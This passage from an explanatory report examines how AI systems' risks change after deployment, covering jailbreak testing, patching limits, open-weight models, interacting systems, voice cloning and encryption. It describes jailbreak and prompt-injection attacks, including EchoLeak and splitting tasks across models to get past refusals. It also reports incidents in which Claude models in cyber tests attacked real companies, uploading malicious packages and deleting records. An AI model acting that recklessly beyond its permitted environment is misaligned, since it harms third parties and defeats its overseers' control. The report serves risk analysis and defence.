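AI products contain ordinary software, which attackers also exploit. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's list for early 2026, 28 were in AI products such as tools for building models, running agents and automating workflows. In one workflow tool, attackers stole login credentials and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Such flaws are in the code around the model, so engineers can patch them in the usual way.

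Evidence about the models' own safeguards comes mainly from testers. The UK AI Security Institute (2025), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that every system it tested had universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that get past a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. These attacks had become harder to find in at least one area. For requests about biological misuse, experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later.

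That comparison involves only two models and one kind of misuse, and safeguards were weaker in areas where developers had invested less. The testers were specialists, so their success shows what a skilled and determined attacker could do, but not how many people try, how many succeed, or whether anyone causes harm with the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise concludes that safeguards are improving but that skilled attackers can often get around them. It treats the safeguards' effectiveness in real use as uncertain.

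Medical devices provide evidence from real use, though mostly about accidental failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

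The share of these devices that are eventually recalled will probably exceed 6.3%, since many had been on the market for only a short time. The share of recalls that came early is probably too high, because a device authorised in 2024 could not yet have had a late one. Manufacturers may also recall a device for a fault unrelated to its AI, and in the US a recall can be a correction that leaves the device in use. The figures show that problems regularly surface soon after authorisation, but they do not measure how many patients were harmed or how many faults went unreported.

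### Why patching a learned model is different

Programmers can often fix a mistake in ordinary code by changing a few lines, but a learned model has no such lines to change. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) conclude that patches for learned models often fix a weakness only partly and at considerable cost.

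Their main example is image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly changing a picture. In a competition to fix this weakness, the winning entry needed additional training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%, and the same kinds of changes still fooled it more than half the time. A provider that adopted this fix would accept 17 more errors per 100 ordinary pictures for a partial defence against attacks that might never happen.

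Cost alone can rule out a fix. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3, it decided that the problem did not justify retraining, at an estimated $4.6 million. A fix can also reduce one weakness but worsen another. Lohn and Hoffman describe a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from a classifier but may make it easier to cause the classifier to detect a tank where there is none. When models adapt to each user, such as speech recognition trained on one person's voice, each copy may have different weaknesses. The provider then cannot tell from a version number which customers are at risk, or confirm that one patch has protected them all.

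Newer defences for language models have smaller drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested filters that Anthropic built to screen a model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed about 24% more computing. Because the filters are separate from the model, the provider can update them without retraining the model.

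But a defence that stops known attacks may fail against new variants. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported that attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. A provider that patches its model and tests it only against the attack that prompted the patch will make the same mistake.

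In 2022, attacks on AI were unreliable outside the laboratory, which still offered some reassurance. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a missile launcher painted to deceive a classifier, where a single frame from an angle at which the paint failed could reveal the launcher. The same reassurance doesn't apply to chatbots, because an attacker can type text directly into the system, see at once whether the attack worked, and try again.

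Providers of hosted models, which run on the provider's own computers, have one advantage over most software companies: they can change the system for every user at once. A fix that works protects everyone the same day, without the 87-day wait for organisations to install a patch.

### Models that cannot be recalled

Open-weight models lack this advantage. The developer can publish an improved version but cannot change or delete copies already downloaded. Users can also remove many of the safeguards by training the model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both as distinctive risks of open-weight release.

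Ablon and Bogart call a vulnerability immortal if the vendor no longer maintains the product, because it will never be patched. In a downloaded model, every weakness is immortal unless the person who holds the copy replaces it. A well-meaning company may do so, but someone who values the old version because its safeguards are easy to remove will not. Old software has caused similar trouble. Lohn and Hoffman recall that the 2017 WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard because the service relied on old Windows systems for which no patch was available.

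The consequences depend on how capable the downloaded models are. According to Poireault, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the most advanced models in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months previously. So if the provider of a leading hosted model removes a dangerous ability, an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw may still offer something similar within the year.

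The risk from an AI system built on an open-weight model is easier to reduce than the risk from the model itself. If a bank's chatbot uses such a model and someone publishes an attack on the model, the bank can add a filter, switch to another model or shut the chatbot down. These steps protect the bank's customers but don't affect a criminal who runs the same model at home. The risk from that use can fall only if the criminal's targets improve their own defences.

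### Does finding and fixing flaws make systems safer?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether searching for flaws in released software was worth the effort. The usual justification is that every flaw found and fixed leaves one fewer for attackers. If so, flaws in a given product should become scarcer, and people should find them less often over time. Rescorla found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he examined, and other factors might have explained the decline in the fourth. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for long periods.

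A simple inequality shows what the dispute depends on. Let q be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw without help, and measure harm as a share of what they would do with it if nobody fixed it. Let d be the share that a fix prevents. It is less than 1 if attackers can switch to another flaw. Let u be the share that publication causes, because attackers learn of the flaw before all users have patched. Publishing and fixing the flaw lowers the expected harm if

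u < q × d.

Suppose q is 0.4 and u is 0.1. If attackers have no other flaw to use, d is 1, and the fix prevents four times as much harm as publication causes. If they can replace nine tenths of the lost attacks through other flaws, d is 0.1 and the right-hand side falls to 0.04. Publication then causes 2.5 times as much harm as the fix prevents, which is the outcome Rescorla worried about.

Ablon and Bogart's data suggest that q depends heavily on how long a product stays in use. Outsiders rediscovered about 6% of the flaws in their data in a typical year, but 40% over the full 14 years. AI tools that find flaws faster would raise q. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting when they become public, q is 1, and mainly defenders learn from the publication. For a hosted AI model, u can be close to zero, because the provider can apply a fix for every user before disclosing the flaw. Fixing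 a known weakness in such a model therefore almost always lowers the risk, unless the fix introduces a new weakness.

The best-known reply to Rescorla, *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), concerns d. It studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority. It traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and fifteen releases, and established when each had entered the code, which Rescorla's database did not record reliably. Of the 140, 87 had been there since the first release in the study, and it took at least 2.6 years for half of these to be found.

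Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In a statistical model, the rate fell from about one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. By the same model, an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 40 still in the code. The number remaining was therefore falling, but slowly. The estimate of what remained is less secure than the decline in reports, because this was the only one of the seven models Ozment and Schechter tried that fitted the data acceptably.

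They chose OpenBSD partly because a failure to find improvement there would have made improvement unlikely in less careful projects. But improvement in OpenBSD does not prove that other projects improved. They also had no record of how hard people were looking for flaws. If researchers lose interest in old code, reports fall even though the flaws remain. Later work extends the finding but does not solve this problem. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. It concluded that both had become less vulnerable, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

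Alexopoulos and colleagues found less reason for optimism. The average age of fixed flaws rose by about 43 days a year. They think it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them than that few new flaws were entering the code. If mostly old flaws had remained to be found, the exponential shape of the age distribution should have changed, and it did not. Still, fixed flaws were on average younger than the surrounding code, and in some projects the gap was widening, which suggests that the oldest parts may be maturing. Maturity is hard to confirm, however. An automated testing tool found two of the longest-lived flaws in their data, both about 13 years old, in Linux's USB software two years after researchers had reported a batch of flaws there.

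Most of the evidence that weaknesses become scarcer as they are fixed therefore concerns old code that people keep repairing but otherwise leave alone. Developers rarely maintain an AI model this way. They tend to replace it within a year or two, and each new model brings its own weaknesses. Nobody has shown that a language model has a fixed supply of weaknesses that could run out.

Ozment and Schechter had no direct measure of the effort needed to find a weakness. The British tests provide one, and it rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. But those times come from two different models, so the rise is evidence that developers learned to build better safeguards; it doesn't show whether either model became safer after its release. The older model may still be broken in 10 minutes, or in less time by an attacker with better tools. Attackers who share what they find also need to do the work only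 once. If one expert spends seven hours on an exploit and 1,000 people then use it, the work comes to about 25 seconds per user.

To test directly whether fixes lower an AI system's risk, researchers would follow one deployed system through successive patches. After each patch, they would attack it with the best techniques then available, record how much effort they needed, and compare the results with the misuse the provider detects among real users.

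## How does connecting a system to others create new risk?

Connecting an AI system to others can create risks that testing each system alone would not reveal. The system may receive inputs unlike those it was tested on, gain access to something an attacker wants, or give another system an ability it lacked. Its parameters and software (S in the formula above) can stay the same after the assessment while its environment, E(t), changes.

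### Data passed between systems

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four high-risk AI systems from different providers. Each has its own conformity assessment and performs acceptably alone. A risk scorer estimates how likely a patient is to die or suffer major complications within 30 days. An anaesthesia adviser suggests doses during the operation, with more cautious doses for patients with high scores. Afterwards, a ward monitor tracks vital signs and raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, which spares staff false alarms. A bed planner then uses the monitor's estimates to help decide who can go home.

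The provider of the risk scorer now recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably does not count as a substantial modification. But a given score no longer indicates quite the same risk as before, and the ward monitor may receive inputs outside the range on which its own provider validated it. The monitor's performance can therefore fall even though nobody has changed it.

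A better component can make the whole chain worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old scorer gave some elderly patients a 12% risk when their true risk was 8%. The ward monitor uses its sensitive setting for anyone scored above 10%, and in tests that setting caught these patients' deterioration in time. After the update, the scorer correctly gives them 8%, so the monitor moves them to the less sensitive setting and the alarm comes later.

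The scorer's provider sees only that accuracy has improved, and the monitor's provider sees no change in its own software. Anyone tracking the scores that reach the monitor could detect the shift with the statistical methods for drift, but would still have to find out how it affected patients. CERRE made up the case to explore the law, so the example shows how such a failure could happen but not how often.

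AI agents can pass on errors from other systems they rely on. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang, 2026) studied set-ups in which a strong model delegates work to weaker ones. Five models that were almost never unsafe on their own repeated a corrupted sub-agent's error in 751 of 757 trials, or 99%. This figure does not measure how often sub-agents become corrupted. But Wang also found that, under specific conditions, attacks that leading models had long resisted worked again on two widely used coding products, Claude Code and Codex. When a weak model did the reading, the whole system was about as safe as the weak model. A provider that switches to a cheaper sub-agent could therefore undo much of the protection its main model offers.

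### Access and authority

An assistant that only summarises web pages can do little damage if a page contains hidden instructions. It becomes more dangerous once it can also read private files and send information out. Attackers may then plant text that the model mistakes for an instruction (prompt injection) and obtain files they could not open directly. According to *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that prompt injection can do more harm when a system combines untrusted content with privileged tools. A company might add these useful, ordinary connections months apart, and the risk would jump only when it added the last one.

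In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. The flaw could have let an outsider obtain confidential information without any employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft found no sign that the flaw had affected any customers.

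Agents can also give one another authority that nobody intended. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* using skills, packaged procedures that an agent can load for a particular job. They gave each of five models 401 opportunities to install a harmful skill. On average, the models installed it 1.1% of the time. Given the same opportunity, a prior favourable assessment from a separate review skill raised the average to 83.9%. Four of the models then installed the harmful skill at least 96% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 25% of the time.

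In another of their experiments, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance and privacy. The average approval rate was 15.7% with unrelated background text, 27.0% with text related to the decision, and 34.0% when another skill had supplied a favourable but non-binding opinion. The related text made two models slightly more cautious. The experiments all ran in simulated environments without the access controls and other checks a company might have.

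### Complementary abilities

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a project that connected camera glasses to a face-search engine, a language model and people-search websites. Every component was already on the market, but together they could identify strangers in public and find personal details such as home addresses. The students did not release their software, and they published advice on how to have one's data removed from such services. An assessor who examined only the glasses would have seen the familiar problem of recording people without their consent, but no way to find out where those people live.

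Language models can complement each other in a similar way. A leading model may have the skill for a harmful task but refuse to do it, while a weaker model may comply but lack the skill. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split harmful tasks so that the stronger model received only parts that were harmless in themselves, and the weaker model did the rest. They also tested each model alone, both on the whole task and on the same task split into parts. The split-task test matters because splitting a task might help even a single model.

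| Task | Models | Weaker model alone (best result) | Stronger model alone (best result) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate vulnerability | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a deliberate vulnerability | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Code with a deliberate vulnerability | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
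| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion v1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 30.0% |

The stronger model received only harmless requests in these combinations, so its safeguards did not fail and better refusal training would not have helped. The experiment used 300 coding tasks, 130 hacking tasks and 100 image descriptions of the kind shown. One language model wrote the coding and hacking tasks and another graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a grading error large enough to explain a jump from 3% to 43% is implausible.

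Jones and colleagues expect the risk from combining models to grow, because success generally rose as either model improved. But their results suggest a limit. Mixtral could already do a quarter of the coding tasks alone, and help from the stronger model added only six percentage points. As freely available models improve, an attacker will need a second model for fewer tasks, mainly the hardest ones. For the rest, the harm would come from a single unguarded model.

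*SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, warns against attributing every failure among connected agents to the connection. The comparison has to include each part alone, as it did here. A later experiment by Xie and colleagues also tested each part alone. They paired a skill that could only find a target, such as a file or device, with one that could act on it. With both skills available, nine newer models produced a harmful outcome in 33.6% of trials on average, although the instructions never told them to chain the skills for harm. With one skill alone, the average was at most 1.4%. This difference is harder to interpret, because a trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the target that the first had found, which could hardly happen with a single skill. The differences between models are more informative, because they show that the risk from the same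 two skills depends heavily on the model. With neutral instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 never produced the harmful outcome, while DeepSeek-V4 did so in 91.5% of trials.

### Why safe parts can form an unsafe whole

In the late 1980s the computer scientist Daryl McCullough proved that two secure components can form an insecure system. In a simplified version of his example, two devices, A and B, handle secret messages. Each counts the secret messages it sends and receives, then publishes only whether the total is odd or even. Each also sends a random number of dummy messages, so the published result reveals nothing about the real ones.

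When the two devices are connected, each sends its dummy messages to the other. B counts only the messages that pass between them, while A also counts the real messages from its users. If one device publishes "odd" and the other "even", an outsider knows that A's users sent an odd number of messages, and therefore at least one. Neither device has malfunctioned, and each result alone is still random. The information leaks because both counts now include the same dummy messages.

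*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result about abilities. If a forbidden outcome requires two abilities at once and each of two agents has only one of them, the agents can reach the outcome together but not alone. An assessor would miss this danger by drawing a diagram in which every arrow leads from one ability to another, because anything two agents can reach together in such a diagram is something at least one of them could already reach alone. The diagram also needs steps that require two abilities jointly. This minimal example proves that checking the components cannot guarantee the safety of the whole, but most real combinations may still be harmless.

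Accidents can also arise from the way components interact. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its components. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most probably, the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as touchdown, and it shut down the engines while the craft was still descending. Both the legs and the software worked as specified.

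Some guarantees still hold after components are connected. McCullough also defined a stricter form of security that has this property, and engineers can aim for guarantees of that kind. The €500 payment limit described earlier is an example, as long as no new connection bypasses it.

Without such guarantees, someone has to test the combinations, and their number grows quickly. Twenty systems form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. A 21st system adds 20 pairs and 190 triples. If each pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful interaction, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful pair among the 190 would be

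1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰ ≈ 17%.

Applying the same rate to the 1,140 triples gives 68%. Xie and colleagues use a formula of this form for chains of skills, but only as a rough guide, because real failures are not independent.

A deployer can shorten the list by finding out which systems exchange data. The hospital's four systems form six pairs, but only three of those exchange data directly. The provider of a widely available model cannot shorten its list this way, because attackers can combine any systems they can reach.

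### Abilities gained after release

A finished model can also become more capable when someone connects it to better software. Tools such as a web browser let it find information and take actions. Agent software, often called a scaffold or harness, lets it plan, call those tools and check its work over many steps. Users can also pay for more computing time per answer. Some improvements involve further training, which changes the model, but many leave its parameters unchanged.

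In 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for such improvements. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with the help of an enhancement, and reaching that score without it would have taken a larger amount C′. The compute-equivalent gain is then

C′/C.

Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5. Toolformer, a small model further trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. The further training cost about 0.1% as much as the original training. One agent program needed no further training and had a gain of more than 10 on a coding test, but running it cost about 80 times as much as running the model alone.

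These estimates came from other researchers' published results, and a large gain on one test may not carry over to another. Davidson and colleagues still suggested a safety buffer, because many people can afford to build enhancements. Protective measures would start at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous.

Newer measurements show that the gain varies widely. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three kinds of agent software across five models on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of software changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points when runs affected by a technical defect were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was about 6 points. One of the three programs had different tools, which may explain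 part of these differences. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their software, but the results did not support this.

On coding tests, the choice of software makes a smaller difference for recent models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the older GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of one set of tasks, depending on the software, while two versions of Claude Opus solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that agent software affected the cost of open-weight models more than their accuracy, but the models tested solved between 87% and 99% of the tasks, which leaves little room for software to help. Software can improve results more for small models on unfamiliar tasks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across four tests when used directly. With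 the best software that other AI models had written for it, it outperformed the larger GPT-5.4, used directly, on all four.

Models do much better on cyber tasks when they are given more computing time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit on tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon of the most advanced models from about 2 hours to about 14. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a health test, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work,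 for example by running code.

A test result applies to the agent software and computing limit that the testers used. If they stopped at 2.5 million tokens because more would have been too expensive, a fall in prices could let ordinary users complete longer tasks with the same model. Greater ability does not always mean less safe behaviour, though. Starace cites a study by Gringras of 62,808 test runs, which found that agent software had little effect on measured safety when the question format was the same. The added ability would still help someone who already wants to misuse a model.

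### Tests that were online by mistake

Sometimes nobody knows that a connection exists. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

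Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same episode, it usually continued the attack.

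Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline. The same actions would have harmed nobody in a closed environment, so the open connection turned a test into a real attack. But the connection was not the only cause. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also behaved badly by dismissing evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing the task recklessly. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

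Tests before release had not revealed how serious this behaviour was. Anthropic had never run a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. The models had tried to solve their exercises as instructed, so Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where its safeguards would also be active. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

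One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August, even though the evidence had been in its own transcripts all along. A provider can therefore have a complete record of what its system did and still not know that the system was connected to the outside world.

### Can providers forbid unforeseen combinations?

A provider might argue that it assessed its system for a stated purpose and that anyone who connects it to something else does so at their own risk. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, and the AI Act partly supports it. A company that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly prohibited such a change. CERRE points out that the Act does not specify what form the prohibition must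 take or whether the provider must back it with technical measures. The Act gives no such exemption to suppliers whose systems become components of a high-risk system.

A ban reduces risk only if people obey it or the provider can detect violations. According to CERRE, a provider that offers a general-purpose system to many customers online may be unable to monitor everything they do with it. In the experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, the stronger model received only harmless requests, so its provider would have had no obvious violation to detect. A ban on unforeseen connections would not have helped the hospital either, because the ward monitor's provider had designed the monitor to use the risk scores, but nobody had foreseen how an update to the scorer would affect it.

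Like the operating limits discussed earlier, restrictions work better when software enforces them. The ward monitor could accept scores only from versions of the risk scorer that the monitor's provider had validated it with, and otherwise apply the sensitive setting to every patient. This would cause more false alarms, which the less sensitive setting was meant to avoid. Software could likewise stop an assistant from sending information out once it has read text from an unknown source. This would block leaks like EchoLeak, but the assistant would then need human approval to answer an email from a new customer.

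The alternative is to test the systems together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises deployers to do this even if each agent has already passed its own safety evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this is harder than testing each agent alone. Testers need all the agents in the deployer's configuration, and must let them interact over many rounds because some failures take time to develop and spread. In CERRE's example, only the hospital has all four systems in one place, so it would have to organise the test and repeat it whenever a provider issued an update that might affect the other systems. If each provider released four such updates a year, the hospital would need to run 16 rounds of testing annually.

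## How can progress in another technology make an unchanged system riskier?

An unchanged system becomes riskier when attackers acquire better tools, even if nobody connects it to anything new. In the formula above, E(t) changes while S stays the same. This has already happened to one kind of AI system, the software banks use to recognise customers by their voices. Encryption, old software and published data have become less secure in a similar way, and these cases give a better idea of how fast the risk can rise and when defenders can keep up.

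### Voice verification at banks

Voice verification software compares a caller's speech with an earlier recording of the customer and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. HSBC introduced it for British customers in 2016. Banks needed something new because criminals could easily obtain the personal details that security questions rely on, as James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. A voice was harder to steal, though the software could be fooled. In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account on the eighth attempt by mimicking his voice. However, an impostor needed a twin or a gifted mimic for each victim.

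Voice cloning removed that obstacle. Studies from MIT and Google showed that one minute of recorded speech was enough for a convincing copy, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). Microsoft's VALL-E model, presented in January 2023, needed only three seconds. The following month, a Vice reporter used a free AI-generated recording to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank (IAPP, *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording*, 2023). FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, lists a case from April 2023 in which a Wall Street Journal reporter fooled her bank with a voice clone. Both reporters had all the recordings and account details they needed, so their cases show that the attack could work but not how often it would succeed.

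In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner (2023) found that a single four-second attack on Amazon's commercial system succeeded 10% of the time, and that the rate passed 40% within 30 seconds of trying. Against some less sophisticated systems, it reached 99% after six attempts. Suppose a bank's software wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 strangers who speak in their own voices. An impostor whose cloned voice succeeds one time in ten is then 100 times as likely to get in, although the software has not changed. The bank can demand a closer match, but it will then turn away more of its real customers.

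Attempts have also become more common. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and that voice fraud in banking rose roughly another 30% in 2025. These figures are a loose guide to the risk from voice verification, because criminals also use cloned voices to deceive employees, for example by posing as a finance director to request a payment. U.S. Bank notes that the FBI added a section on AI fraud to its annual report on internet crime in 2026.

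Banks have responded mainly by adding other checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes plans to combine the voice check with a PIN or a security question, and to use software that detects synthetic speech. If 2% of impostors know the PIN and 10% can pass the voice check, and the two are independent, 1 in 500 will pass both. A security question adds less protection, since it relies on the kind of personal details that banks adopted voice checks to replace. The change has been slow. US senators were already questioning large banks about cloned voices by early 2024. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity and that AI had "fully defeated" it. Senapati quotes the remark in *From Voice to Device Biometrics*, published on the website of a company that sells AI to banks.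 The Waterloo results suggest that "fully" was too strong for the better systems. In October 2026 Il Sole 24 Ore was still asking Italian banks how they kept cloned voices out (*Voice cloning e banche*).

EU payment rules require biometric checks to have a "very low probability of an unauthorised party being authenticated as the payer". The requirement isn't tied to a particular date, so better cloning can push a system below this standard even if neither the system nor the rule changes. An unsigned article on longform.social argues that voice recognition already falls below the standard, whatever other checks accompany it. That argument is too sweeping, because success rates differ so much between systems. The AI Act offers little help, since its list of high-risk uses excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. *New anti-deepfake rules ignore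 a key risk AI creates for banks* (Jakimenko, 2026) criticises the lack of rules on identity verification.

### Encryption keys

Engineers can often forecast how the security of encryption will decline. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Finding them takes more computing when the number is larger, so a key of fixed length becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper.

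In 2020, researchers set the public factoring record at 829 bits, using thousands of computers over several months (Hall, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). That record stood until September 2026, when it was broken twice. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Weis had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

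The work required to factor a large number n with the best public method grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, or some 900 GPU-years. That is a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs, if memory and coordination cause no extra delay. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis also thinks many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could break 1,024-bit keys. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two further ways to reduce the work needed to attack such keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

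*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an online tracker, estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the current standard, would still take about 35 billion times as much work as the record, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. The September records therefore mainly threaten equipment that still uses keys the US government told its agencies to stop using for new signatures by the end of 2013, more than a decade before the records were set.

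A mathematical discovery gives no such warning. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but the actual risk rises only as attackers learn of them. Both companies have therefore restricted access to the findings.

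The statement does not name any algorithm, and it withholds the methods and the exact dates of discovery. It says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Government notices issued three days earlier were harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that one notice, from three federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat, while another, from the National Security Agency alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The secrecy is reasonable, because publication would help attackers long before most organisations could switch. But it means the provider of a deployed system cannot tell whether that system is affected. The provider's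 practical options are to replace all the older public-key methods or to wait and hope the system is safe.

### Mosca's rule

Attackers can copy encrypted data today and decrypt them once the cipher breaks. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple rule for this problem. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to migrate to a new cipher, and z the years until the old cipher breaks. Some data will be exposed if

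x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to a new cipher takes 5 years, and the current cipher will be broken in 12. Records encrypted just before the migration ends in year 5 must stay secret until year 15, so they are exposed for the last 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 years of that period. Records encrypted in the first two years stay safe because they no longer need to be secret when the cipher is broken.

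The hospital cannot choose z and usually has little control over x, so it has to shorten y. If it migrated in two years, the exposure would disappear. But if z turned out to be 8 years, even records encrypted today would be exposed for two years, no matter how fast the hospital migrated. Anthropic and OpenAI have shortened their own y by moving the end of their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

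The rule's weakness is that nobody knows z. A leading estimate from 2019 was that a quantum computer would need 20 million qubits (its basic units) and eight hours to break a 2,048-bit RSA key. By 2025, better algorithms had cut the number of qubits to fewer than a million, with a running time of less than a week, under the same hardware assumptions. No such machine exists, and *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with the relevant algorithm. It also lists the US timetable, which discourages the older methods from 2030 and forbids them from 2035. Officials drew up that timetable before the December announcement, so z may be shorter than they assumed for whichever algorithms the labs have weakened.

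### Old software and new tools

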